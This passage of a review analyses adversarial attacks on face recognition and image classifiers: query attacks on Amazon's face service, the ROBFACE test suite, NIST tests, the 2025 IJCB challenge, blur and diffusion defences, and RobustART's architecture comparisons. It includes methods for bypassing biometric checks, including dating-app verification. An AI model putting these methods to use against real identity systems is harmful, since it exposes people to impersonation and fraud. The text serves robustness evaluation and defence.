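The detector results are harder to interpret because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pipeline, at a false acceptance rate of 5%. LowKey images built for MTCNN had about the same average similarity to other photographs of the person in the OpenCV and CenterFace systems (0.18 and 0.17), but 66% dodged the OpenCV system and 94% dodged the CenterFace system. The OpenCV system probably had a looser threshold, which would make it harder to dodge. A bank would use a much stricter threshold than either, so a wrong guess about the detector would probably lower a dodging attacker's success rate less there. The study didn't test impersonation.

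An attack can also change how the face is cropped. The main experiment reused the crop from the unaltered photograph, but a real system detects the face again in the altered one. Doing this with MTCNN produced crops that overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. That small shift raised the average similarity for LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30, so the attack was weaker even with the right detector.

Testers can reduce the problem by building each attack against several detectors and resizing methods at once. This raised LowKey's success rate against the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%, and the momentum attack's from 69% to 89%. But the detectors used to build the attacks came from the same software library as those in the test, so these figures may not hold for a commercial detector that nobody outside the company has seen.

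### One hundred comparisons with Amazon's service

Kim and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fool a commercial service without a long series of queries. For each target, they submitted one batch of 100 comparisons and used the scores to generate a new face. No comparison depended on an earlier score, so a detector that looks for step-by-step searching would have had little to detect. They also had to compare all 4,950 pairs of their own 100 images, but only once.

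A new face counted as a success only if the service matched it to the target and it had a trait the target lacked, such as a different sex. The table gives the range of success rates across the traits tested on three datasets. The first two rows use the better of two face generators.

| Target photographs | Score of 80, no queries | Score of 80, 100 comparisons | Score of 99, no queries | Score of 99, 100 comparisons |
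|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 24–48% | 86–91% | 2–7% | 5–6% |
| FairFace | 0–0.01% | 91–94% | 0% | 12–14% |
| CelebA-HQ | 22–63% | 92–99% | 1–7% | 9–41% |

At Amazon's default score of 80, the comparisons made a very large difference. The service would have scored almost perfectly in a transfer test on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race. It is unclear why transfer failed there but worked moderately well on the other two datasets.

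The stricter threshold of 99 stopped most of the attacks. On LFW, the comparisons gave no consistent advantage at this threshold. Kim and colleagues report a highest success rate of 13.7% at 99, but their own results on CelebA-HQ reach 41%. The same group's improved attack of 2026 defeated the stricter threshold too.

The researchers also made fake profile pictures from their own selfies and registered them on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The pictures passed each app's live face check, which is supposed to compare a live person with the profile picture, and received verification badges. This is worrying because the researchers had prepared them by querying Amazon rather than the apps. But they used only their own faces and don't say how many attempts failed.

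An operator could withhold the scores and return only decisions, or add noise to the scores. Kim and colleagues expect either measure to weaken their attack, although they think European rules on explaining automated decisions may require scores. For a tester, both measures have a drawback similar to that of defences that hide gradients, because they weaken the query attack without changing the network. An attacker with a good surrogate model can still transfer adversarial examples to it.

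A stricter threshold makes the underlying task harder. The estimated number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the cosine threshold. For embeddings of 512 numbers, a threshold of 0.342 requires about 60 comparisons and a threshold of 0.542 about 150, which is still few for an attacker. A prototype trained from the start for a stricter threshold reduced the attack's success by over 80% compared with two other models, at the same number of queries.

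### Preparing the attack in advance

A fixed set of images avoids both the search and the need for scores. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, built one called ROBFACE. It covers eight kinds of change: small changes under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For each kind, they proceeded as follows:

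1. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from three public datasets and altered one photograph in each pair, using the gradients of an ArcFace model.
2. They saved an altered version whenever it moved the model's answer further than any earlier version. This produced candidates of every strength, from harmless to very damaging. For glasses, there were about 600,000.
3. They ran full PGD attacks on a group of face models to find each one's robust accuracy.
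4. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best selections so far, searched for a small subset of the candidates. It favoured subsets on which the scores of five tuning models correlated closely with their PGD results. It also favoured strong attacks and a wide spread of scores.
5. The final subset became the test. A new system judges each pair once, and its score is the share it still gets right.

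The published version has between 1,251 and 3,360 cases for each kind of change. The glasses test, for instance, has 2,334.

Zhang and Sun report correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 between ROBFACE scores and PGD results, but these figures include the five models used for tuning. On the unseen models alone, the average correlation was 0.95, with a spread of 0.05. That is encouraging but rests on only three models. Three pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from a normal distribution would reach a correlation of 0.95 about one time in ten. Similar results on eight kinds of change make chance a less likely explanation, though they all come from the same three models.

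The selection step can also fail badly. When Zhang and Sun removed the preference for strong attacks and a wide spread, the glasses test's correlation with PGD was perfect on the tuning models but −0.83 on the unseen ones, which it ranked in nearly reverse order. Choosing glasses at random instead of using the saved candidates reduced the overall correlation from 0.90 to 0.19.

The claimed speed-up of more than 200 times is roughly right but depends on the comparison. On average over nine models, testing one kind of change takes 40 seconds with ROBFACE and about 5,750 seconds with PGD, a factor of 143. For individual models, the factor ranges from 50 to 426. ROBFACE is 224 times faster than CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from how steeply a network's output can change. Building the set takes nearly ten hours for each kind of change, plus the PGD attacks on the tuning models, so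 ROBFACE saves time overall only after about a dozen systems.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

A fixed test set like ROBFACE can't adapt to the system under test. It contains only changes that worked to some degree on other networks, whereas PGD searches for the weak point of each network. A system may pass because the set misses its weak points, and its score will then overstate its robustness.

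Zhang and Sun answer that the scores only have to rank systems correctly. Suppose full attacks leave three systems with 5%, 15% and 25% robust accuracy, and the fixed set gives them 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. A developer can use the fixed set to check whether a new version is more robust than the last one, and a buyer can use it to choose the best of the three. But a buyer who reads 80% as a measure of security will greatly overestimate it. In the lighting test, the ranking was correct, but the scores differed visibly from the PGD results.

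This argument is reasonable for comparing similar systems, but weaker when the systems differ in ways that affect transfer. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred best within families of networks, and an ArcFace model generated all of ROBFACE's candidates, so a network of an unusual design might rank too high. The models in the study also had no special defences, so the correlations don't show how the set would rank an adversarially trained model or one that blurs its input.

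Cropping causes a further difficulty. In Zhang and Sun's worked example, the test images are 112 pixels wide and go straight into the network. A commercial service would detect and crop the face again, which could destroy part of the pattern. Given Croft and colleagues' results, two services with the same network but different detectors might well receive different scores. It would be useful to repeat the correlation test on complete systems.

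Developers could also train on a public set to raise their scores. Zhang and Sun tried this with one model, and its score on glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. When they reran the selection with a different secret random seed, which picked other candidates, the score fell to 0.52. They attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since training on the set is a form of adversarial training. That may be true, but they don't report a full PGD attack on the retrained model, which would have settled the question. A new seed also doesn't change how candidates are generated. Because the code and the original photographs are public, a developer could produce a similar pool and train on all of it.

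### What NIST tests

The US standards institute NIST has a stronger way to stop developers from fitting their software to a test. Developers submit working programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers with secret photographs. On most tracks, each developer can submit one program every four months. Since 2023, NIST has divided this work into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which is about who is in an image, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other properties of the image.

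*FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a NIST presentation, lists the agency's tests: one-to-one verification, searches of many faces, telling twins apart, faces in video, blended photographs, presentation attacks, age estimation and image quality. None of them covers images optimised to fool a particular model, which suggests that NIST doesn't run such a test, unlike the 2025 competition in the next section.

The main tests measure accuracy on ordinary photographs. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports verification results from September 2026, with persistent differences between demographic groups. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to its search test to reach a minimum verification accuracy (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). High accuracy is weak evidence of robustness,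 since RobFR's undefended models were accurate but not robust.

The presentation attack test comes closer. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine images. When an algorithm was allowed to flag at most 1% of genuine images as attacks, the best ones detected every printed or replayed photograph used for impersonation. On one kind of attack meant to avoid recognition, the best algorithm missed 62%.

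NIST has named only three of the nine kinds of attack, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the others. A printed adversarial pattern could be among the other six, but nothing in the published descriptions indicates that it is. The test did not include digitally altered images that bypass the camera. The scope of the international standard, in BSI's *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection testing and reporting*, also includes only attacks at the capture device.

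NIST also runs a test that, like ROBFACE, uses a fixed set of images. The images are morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both might use one passport. NIST describes this risk in its 2025 guidance. *FATE MORPH* reports the share of morphs that match both people when each algorithm's threshold is set to accept one in 10,000 impostor pairs. It plots this against the share of genuine pairs that the algorithm rejects, so readers can see whether an algorithm resists morphs only by rejecting many honest users. Few of the academic benchmarks report both rates.

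A morph is a deliberately altered image, but its maker can blend two faces without using any information about the recognition model. The same is true of many deepfakes. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is adding deepfakes to its tests of remote identity checks. NIST would be well placed to test optimised attacks as well, because it already has the programs on its own computers and could make millions of comparisons without a service charging for them or blocking them.

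## How well did detectors and defences do in the 2025 face recognition competition?

The best detector in the 2025 competition missed about one altered image in 500, but the winning recognition system failed on 71% of genuine pairs after the organisers drew a grid of black lines over a photograph. Unlike NIST, the organisers also tested submitted systems on images optimised to fool a face model. They didn't adapt any of those images to the submitted detectors and defences, so the good results are weak evidence that the systems would withstand an attacker who knows the defence.

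### Ten attacks for training and four for the test

The authentication company Youverse and the University of Coimbra ran the contest as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. In the detection track, a program had to label each photograph as clean or adversarial. In the resilience track, a face recognition system had to keep matching people correctly under attack. Ten groups asked for the data, and the published results cover only five teams.

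The teams received photographs from LFW and CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, along with versions altered by ten attacks. Five of the attacks are variants of FGSM: the basic iterative method, the momentum method, DI²-FGSM (which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step), TI-FGSM (which smooths the gradient) and PI-FGSM. The other five are Carlini-Wagner, the older L-BFGS attack, DeepFool, JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels) and an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

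The organisers used a public ArcFace model as the surrogate and left it out of the evaluation, so the optimised images were transfer attacks. Their private test set had 11,000 genuine and 100,000 impostor pairs of good-quality photographs, similar to visa pictures. They used four methods to make 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts from these pairs.

| Test attack | What it does | Goal |
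|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM | Combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image | Dodging and impersonation |
| PI-FGSM | Takes amplified gradient steps and spreads the excess over neighbouring pixels | Dodging and impersonation |
| Grid occlusion | Draws a grid of black lines | Dodging |
| Most significant bit | Alters the leading binary digits of pixel values | Dodging |

Tremoço and colleagues describe three of these four attacks as unseen in one place and all four in another. At most three were unseen, because PI-FGSM was also in the training data. SI-FGSM was new but closely related to attacks the teams had trained on.

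As defined in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020), PI-FGSM can cover the whole image with noise, within an ordinary ℓ∞ budget. When a step would exceed the budget, the excess goes to a small square of neighbouring pixels, which is the patch. The competition paper describes PI-FGSM as noise in small localised patches, which makes it sound like a digital sticker.

### Finding the altered images

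The organisers took the two detector error rates from presentation attack testing. Here, they are the share of altered images that the detector misses and the share of clean images that it flags. The organisers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

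| Entry | Altered images missed | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

BioLab won with a small convolutional network designed to detect fine-grained traces of tampering. The team trained it to classify each image by which of the ten attacks had produced it, then added up the scores for all ten to decide whether the image was adversarial. Team-Roma gave its network several processed versions of each photograph, such as greyscale and JPEG-compressed ones.

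BioLab's two entries have the same design and nearly the same AUC, but one wrongly flags 3.5% of clean photographs and the other 17%. They differ in training length and decision threshold. Even a detector with a near-perfect AUC is therefore usable only if the operator chooses a suitable threshold. The competition ranked entries on four measures and added up the ranks. SaeidUCC's detector classified every image as clean, so it raised no false alarms and ranked first on that measure.

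Even the winning detector, BioLab-0, would raise enough false alarms to be a problem in practice. If one photograph in 1,000 were adversarial, then in a million photographs it would catch 998 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and flag about 34,700 clean ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, would fall to about 0.05. It scored 0.967 in the competition, where the reported figures imply roughly two clean images for every adversarial one. Team-Roma's detector would catch fewer attacks, 913, but raise only about 4,300 false alarms, a trade-off many operators would prefer.

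Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC on it was 0.773, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. This weakness can't fully explain Team-Roma's high miss rate, although Tremoço and colleagues attribute the miss rate to it. If every attack is compared with the same clean images, the overall AUC is an average of the per-attack values, weighted by the number of images in each attack. Team-Roma's overall AUC of 0.9888 then means that grids made up at most 5% of the altered images. Team-Roma missed 8.7% of the altered images, so at least two-fifths of its misses came from other attacks.

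The small share of grids also means that a detector could miss most of them and still get an excellent overall score.

Detectors trained on known attacks may also miss new ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this by training a detector on artificially perturbed real faces instead of attack images. The competition was only a mild test of this problem because half its test attacks were FGSM variants. A harder test would use images optimised to fool both the recognition system and the detector.

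### Recognising people under attack

The organisers ranked the recognition systems by a robustness score:

robustness score = (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

The equal error rate here includes the attacked images. Team-Roma won with an equal error rate of 25.93% and an attack success rate of 30.84%, which gave it a score of (1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084) = 0.5123. Gradient Ascent's better entry scored 0.4239 and SaeidUCC's scored 0.2393. Random guessing would give 50% for both rates and a score of 0.25, slightly higher than SaeidUCC's.

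The next table gives attack success rates, with equal error rates in brackets, for each team's best entry.

| Photographs | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – (4.1%) | – (12.9%) | – (39.2%) |
| Dodging, grid occlusion | 71.1% (24.2%) | 73.2% (30.1%) | 53.8% (42.8%) |
| Dodging, most significant bit | 81.8% (22.9%) | 99.95% (50.7%) | 95.0% (55.5%) |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% (11.7%) | 27.6% (16.7%) | 41.2% (39.7%) |
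| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% (6.5%) | 20.8% (15.0%) | 41.3% (39.8%) |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% (7.1%) | 13.9% (13.0%) | 46.8% (41.1%) |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% (4.5%) | 10.9% (12.5%) | 47.1% (41.2%) |

It isn't clear how the organisers combined these results into the headline figures. The plain mean of Team-Roma's six success rates is 38.9%, but the headline figure is 30.84%. Weighting the rates by the number of attempts, with equal shares for each method, gives about 19.5%. With the reported equal error rate unchanged, Team-Roma would still come first, scoring 0.45 with the plain mean or 0.60 with the weighted one.

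Its overall equal error rate of 25.93% is also higher than the rate for any single attack. This could happen if the overall figure compares altered genuine pairs with altered impostor pairs, while each row of the table has attacks on only one of the two kinds of pair.

SaeidUCC was the only team to use adversarial training, and its system had an equal error rate of 39% before any attack. Its poor result is therefore very weak evidence about adversarial training, though Tremoço and colleagues present it as a sign that the method depends on implementation details. SI-FGSM dodging was counted as successful on 41% of pairs, but the system would presumably have got most of those wrong without an attack. RobFR's adversarially trained models were far more accurate, with error rates of at most 15% on LFW.

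Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that dodging was easier than impersonation against every team. That holds for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent when the same attack is used for both goals, but impersonation was easier against SaeidUCC's system under both PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM. The two most damaging dodging methods had no impersonation version to compare with.

### Grids and corrupted bits

The highest success rates came from changes that use no information about any face model. One is a grid of black lines, which obstructs part of the image. The other flips the most significant bit of a pixel value. That bit is worth 128, so a value of 200 becomes 72, a shift 16 times as large as the usual budget of 8. Both changes are easy to see and resemble the blur and noise that RobustBench ranks separately from adversarial attacks. A system's failure on them is better described as poor tolerance of damaged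 images.

Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reported that these simple methods consistently defeated biometric systems. But the organisers used them only for dodging, so they did not test whether a grid or corrupted bits could let the wrong person in. At a bank, a customer who uploads a damaged photograph would fail the check and have to try again. The weakness matters more when a system is searching for someone who doesn't want to be found, but an operator could reject photographs with obvious grid lines, and BioLab's detector might be good at spotting them.

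### Did blurring make the winner robust?

Team-Roma used a FaceNet model and first applied a Gaussian blur to each photograph to smooth away adversarial noise. Tremoço and colleagues call the blur remarkably effective against SI-FGSM impersonation, which succeeded on only 6.1% of attempts. But they don't report results for the same model without the blur, and there are two other plausible reasons for the low success rate.

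The organisers built their attacks on ArcFace. In RobFR, attacks transferred best within a family of networks, so the organisers' attacks might have worked poorly on FaceNet even without a blur. Team-Roma had also pretrained its model on CASIA-WebFace, although the competition paper's abstract states that all models were trained only on the data provided. The pretraining probably contributed to the team's equal error rate of 4.1% on unaltered photographs, by far the best in the contest.

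Gradient Ascent cleaned each photograph with a restoration network before recognising the face. Tremoço and colleagues judge this less effective than the blur and suggest that some of the adversarial pattern survived. The table gives little support for that. Under all four optimised attacks, Gradient Ascent's equal error rate rose by less than Team-Roma's. PI-FGSM dodging, for example, raised it from 12.9% to 16.7%, while Team-Roma's rose from 4.1% to 11.7%. SI-FGSM impersonation left Gradient Ascent's rate slightly lower than on unaltered photographs.

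This doesn't prove that restoration is the better defence, because a less accurate system may have less accuracy to lose. Still, Team-Roma's advantage under these attacks came mainly from starting with a better model. The team's blur was least effective against PI-FGSM, perhaps because that attack spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels, and a blur removes the resulting smoother pattern less completely.

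### Attackers who know about the blur

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, prepared their privacy tool for a blur by including one in the optimisation. Slightly rearranged, the tool's objective is to

maximise over x′: the average over models of ½ [ ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · V(x, x′)

where x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, f a model's embedding, A the detection and alignment steps, and G a Gaussian blur. V measures how visible the change is, and α sets how much that counts. The attack thus has to move the embedding of the altered photograph and of its blurred copy at the same time.

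Cherepanova and colleagues tested this on eight face models that blurred their inputs. With unaltered photographs, the closest match in the database was the right person 84% to 90% of the time. Attacks optimised without the blur reduced this rate to between 13% and 23%, and those optimised with it reduced the rate to 1% or less. The attackers didn't need to know the exact blur, since they optimised for a stronger one than the models used. They had more freedom than under a fixed limit on pixel changes, because LowKey limits only how visible the change is.

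*Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a more elaborate defence with the same weakness. The filter repeatedly picks random squares of 3 by 3 pixels and replaces all nine values in each with their average. An optional second step adds random noise and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, to restore the lost detail. The table compares this defence with DiffPure, an earlier one that adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. The last two columns show impersonation success.

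| Defence | Genuine pairs rejected | Four transfer attacks | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 92–95% | 100% |
| Filter only | 6.4% | 1–6% | 28.8% |
| Filter and restoration | 3.2% | 11–33% | 19.8% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 30–42% | 20.4% |

Adding restoration to the filter halved the number of genuine users rejected but let many more transfer attacks through. Some of this difference may be due to the threshold, which was stricter for the filter alone.

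The defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. A white-box attack that ignored the defence succeeded 3.2% of the time against the filter with restoration, while adaptive attacks succeeded 77.4% of the time. Against DiffPure, the rates were 5.0% and 99.4%. The team had set its thresholds using the attack that ignored the defence.

Even 77.4% may be too low, because the adaptive attack calculated its gradient on the cleaned image and applied it directly to the original, without following it back through the filter and the diffusion model. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attacks that follow the gradient back through every denoising step can break diffusion-based defences. Team-Roma's blur is simpler and has no random component, so an attacker could include it in the gradient calculation far more easily.

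The competition appears not to have had a second edition in 2026. The next IJCB hosted a face recognition contest, *Adapting Foundation Models for Face Recognition (IJCB-AFMFR-2026)*, but its two tracks differ in the amount of training data and don't involve attacks. The closest successor is IPLAB's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026*, which concerns adversarial attacks on deepfake detectors. Its organisers have added image compression and social-media-style processing, so an attack must still work after the changes an image would undergo online.

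## Which standard network designs are more robust when trained the same way?

No family of network designs is reliably more robust than the others. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gave 49 standard designs nearly the same ordinary training and found that vision transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks but handled blur and noise worse. Both results depend partly on a training recipe that suits convolutional networks, and the transformers' advantage against attacks applies only to tiny pixel changes. Studies that used adversarial training have ranked different designs first.

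In the 2025 face recognition competition, each team chose its own network, training data and defence, so readers can't tell from the results how much the network contributed. RobustBench's leaderboard has the same problem. To compare designs, researchers have to change the network and keep the training the same.

Most of the designs belong to three families. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. An MLP-Mixer also uses patches but combines their information with fully connected layers.

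An early comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), covered 18 ImageNet models and concluded that architecture matters more to robustness than size. Tang and colleagues object that it ignored differences in training, which may have made architecture look more important than it is.

### What RobustART tested

The 49 designs in RobustART come from 15 families. The benchmark adds about 1,200 networks sampled from three supernets. A supernet is a large network trained so that many smaller ones can use its weights instead of being trained separately. Tang and colleagues also switched eleven training techniques on and off for a few of the standard designs. The project took the equivalent of about 20 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

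All the tests use ImageNet and cover three kinds of noise. Adversarial noise comes from nine attacks, each run at a small, medium and large budget (0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 under ℓ∞). Natural noise includes blur, snow and unusually difficult photographs. System noise comes from slight differences in how software decodes or resizes images.

For aligned training, every standard design trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same batch size, shape of learning-rate schedule and simple changes to the training photographs, such as crops and flips. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers, because the latter two fail to train with SGD. The two groups also had different learning rates and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

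This exception matters because the optimiser alone can greatly change a robustness score. When Tang and colleagues switched a MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from SGD to AdamW, its score under PGD rose from 11.4 to 21.6. AdamW usually lowered the robustness of ordinary ResNets.

### Which designs came first

The table shows the top three designs on some of the tests. ViT, ViTAE, DeiT and Swin are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

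| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M |
| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-B |
| All attacks combined | ViT-B/32 | ViTAE-S | DeiT-B |
| Blur, noise and weather (ImageNet-C) | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-S |
| Decoding and resizing | EfficientNet-B4 | DenseNet-201 | ResNeXt-50 |

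Swin behaved more like a convolutional network than like the other transformers. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Swin limits attention to small windows of the image, much as a convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

Differences within a family were also large. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 are both convolutional, with almost the same number of weights and the same accuracy on unaltered images. For worst-case robustness, which combines all nine attacks, WideResNet-101-2 scored 9.6 and RepVGG-B3 scored 4.1. Under PGD alone at 0.5/255, they scored 36.6 and 23.7.

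Larger networks were usually more robust than smaller ones of the same family, but not in some lightweight families. In EfficientNet, the larger networks were less robust under ℓ∞ attacks. Tang and colleagues suspected that this was because they also take larger input images. Robustness fell in the sampled networks when only the input size increased, which supports this explanation.

Image size may explain part of the effect. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to the same amount, so a larger image allows more total change. Enlarging a square image from 224 to 260 pixels per side raises the maximum ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by 16%. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change directly, and under it the larger EfficientNets were more robust than the smaller ones.

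### A worst-case score that isn't robust accuracy

One of the transformers in RobustART, a ViT-B/16 trained partly on adversarial examples, has a worst-case score of 75.8 but classifies only 74.7% of unaltered images correctly. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The score is high because it counts only images that the model first classified correctly:

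worst-case score = images correct before the attack and under every attack ÷ images correct before the attack

In the earlier ten-image example, the model classified nine images correctly before the attack and three of those stayed correct under it, so this score would be 33%, compared with a robust accuracy of 30%. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that stay correct under attack, which here is 0.758 × 0.747, or 56.6%.

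The next table shows four versions of ViT-B/16 with this correction applied. "Transformer recipe" means the usual settings for this design, with much stronger changes to the training photographs. "Half adversarial" means each training batch was half clean and half adversarial images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, small budget | Share of all images, small budget | Score, medium budget | Score, large budget |
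|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 66.7% | 22.3 | 14.8% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Transformer recipe | 75.1% | 18.7 | 14.0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Aligned, half adversarial | 70.0% | 51.7 | 36.2% | 22.3 | 7.6 |
| Transformer recipe, half adversarial | 74.7% | 75.8 | 56.6% | 17.9 | 0.002 |

The transformer recipe appears to have reduced the ordinary model's robustness by 3.6 points in the published scores, but the loss is less than one point as a share of all images. These scores make inaccurate models look better because a model that already gets many images wrong has fewer left to get wrong.

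The main finding still holds after the correction. WideResNet-101-2 scored 9.6, so it kept at most 9.6% of all images, while the ViT-B/16 with aligned training kept 14.8%.

The last two rows do not compare the recipes fairly because the models had different training budgets. Tang and colleagues give 16/255 for the first and 0.5/255 for the second, and the second model scored 75.8 when tested at the same 0.5/255 it was trained on.

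The zeros in the first two rows limit the ranking more seriously. Without adversarial training, the ViT-B/16 classified no images correctly under attack at the large budget and almost none at the medium one. It beat convolutional networks only at the small budget, where ℓ∞ attacks change each pixel value by at most half a step on the 0–255 scale, too little to save in an ordinary image file.

### Rankings that reverse with the attack

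ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. The AutoAttack result is more reliable because FGSM takes only one step and often misses adversarial inputs that a stronger attack finds.

The perturbation budget can also change which network is more robust. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Both results could be correct, since the two robustness curves may cross.

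Some gains under PGD may also disappear under other attacks. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the correct label, raised an MLP-Mixer's score under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2 to 8.3. Tang and colleagues list label smoothing as part of the aligned recipe, but when they combined all the attacks at the medium budget, the same MLP-Mixer design trained with that recipe scored 0.1. The combined test includes other norms, so the low score doesn't prove that PGD missed weaknesses, but it makes the gain doubtful.

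### Is identical training fair?

Tang and colleagues argue for identical training because extra training techniques can themselves change robustness. Most earlier comparisons trained transformers with strong data augmentation, such as blending two photographs into one, but used little or none for convolutional networks. In RobustART, augmentation usually improved natural robustness but reduced worst-case adversarial robustness. Researchers who used it only for transformers could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of the design. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* adds that early claims that transformers were more robust often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

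But a common recipe also favors some designs over others. Simple crops and flips are normal for a ResNet but leave a transformer unusually weak. The ViT-B/16 trained with the common recipe was 8.5 points less accurate than the one trained with the transformer recipe.

The result on natural noise depends heavily on the training recipe. On ImageNet-C, where the score is 100 minus the error relative to the older network AlexNet, ResNet-50 scored 41.4 and the aligned ViT-B/16 scored 30.0. With the transformer recipe, ViT-B/16 scored 41.5. Adding only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the aligned ViT-B/16's score from 30.0 to 40.5.

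In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about natural noise. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. On the same scale, their ResNet-50 scored 42.1 on ImageNet-C, close to RobustART's figure, but DeiT-S scored 52.0. The best training recipe they found for ResNet-50 raised its score to 47.7, so training explained a little over half of the gap and the design may explain the rest.

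DeiT-S also did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, by 12.2% to 3.2%. This is weaker evidence because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that earlier ResNet-50 models misclassified, which puts any new ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

### What changes when the training changes

Bai and colleagues also trained both networks adversarially with a perturbation budget of 4/255, trying several training recipes. The PGD attack in the table takes 100 steps with the same budget. ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which a network applies to the output of its layers. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is smooth.

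| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Convolutional | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| DeiT-S | Convolutional | 59.9% | 31.9% | – |
| DeiT-S | Transformer, adjusted | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Convolutional | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

ResNet-50 and the transformer were almost equally robust when both were trained with the convolutional recipe, but the transformer led by eight points under PGD when each used its own recipe. Its lead would have been even larger if both had used AdamW, because adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with that optimiser. All three are reasonable ways to compare the two designs.

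The transformer recipe also failed at first, because strong augmentation combined with adversarial changes made the images too hard to learn from. DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

Replacing ReLU with GELU then closed the gap between the two networks. Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. The gap is better explained by this small component, which either family can use, than by attention, though the evidence covers only one pair of networks.

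Training had an even larger effect on robustness to patch attacks. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy when an attacker pasted four textured patches onto each image, and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

These results support tuning the training recipe for each design when choosing a network to deploy. An engineer has no reason to use settings that suit a transformer poorly just to match those of a ResNet. The drawback is that a popular design may win because more people have worked on its recipe. To find out whether attention itself makes a network robust, researchers would have to change one component at a time, as in the GELU test, and try several training settings for each version.

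### Do transformers gain more from adversarial training?

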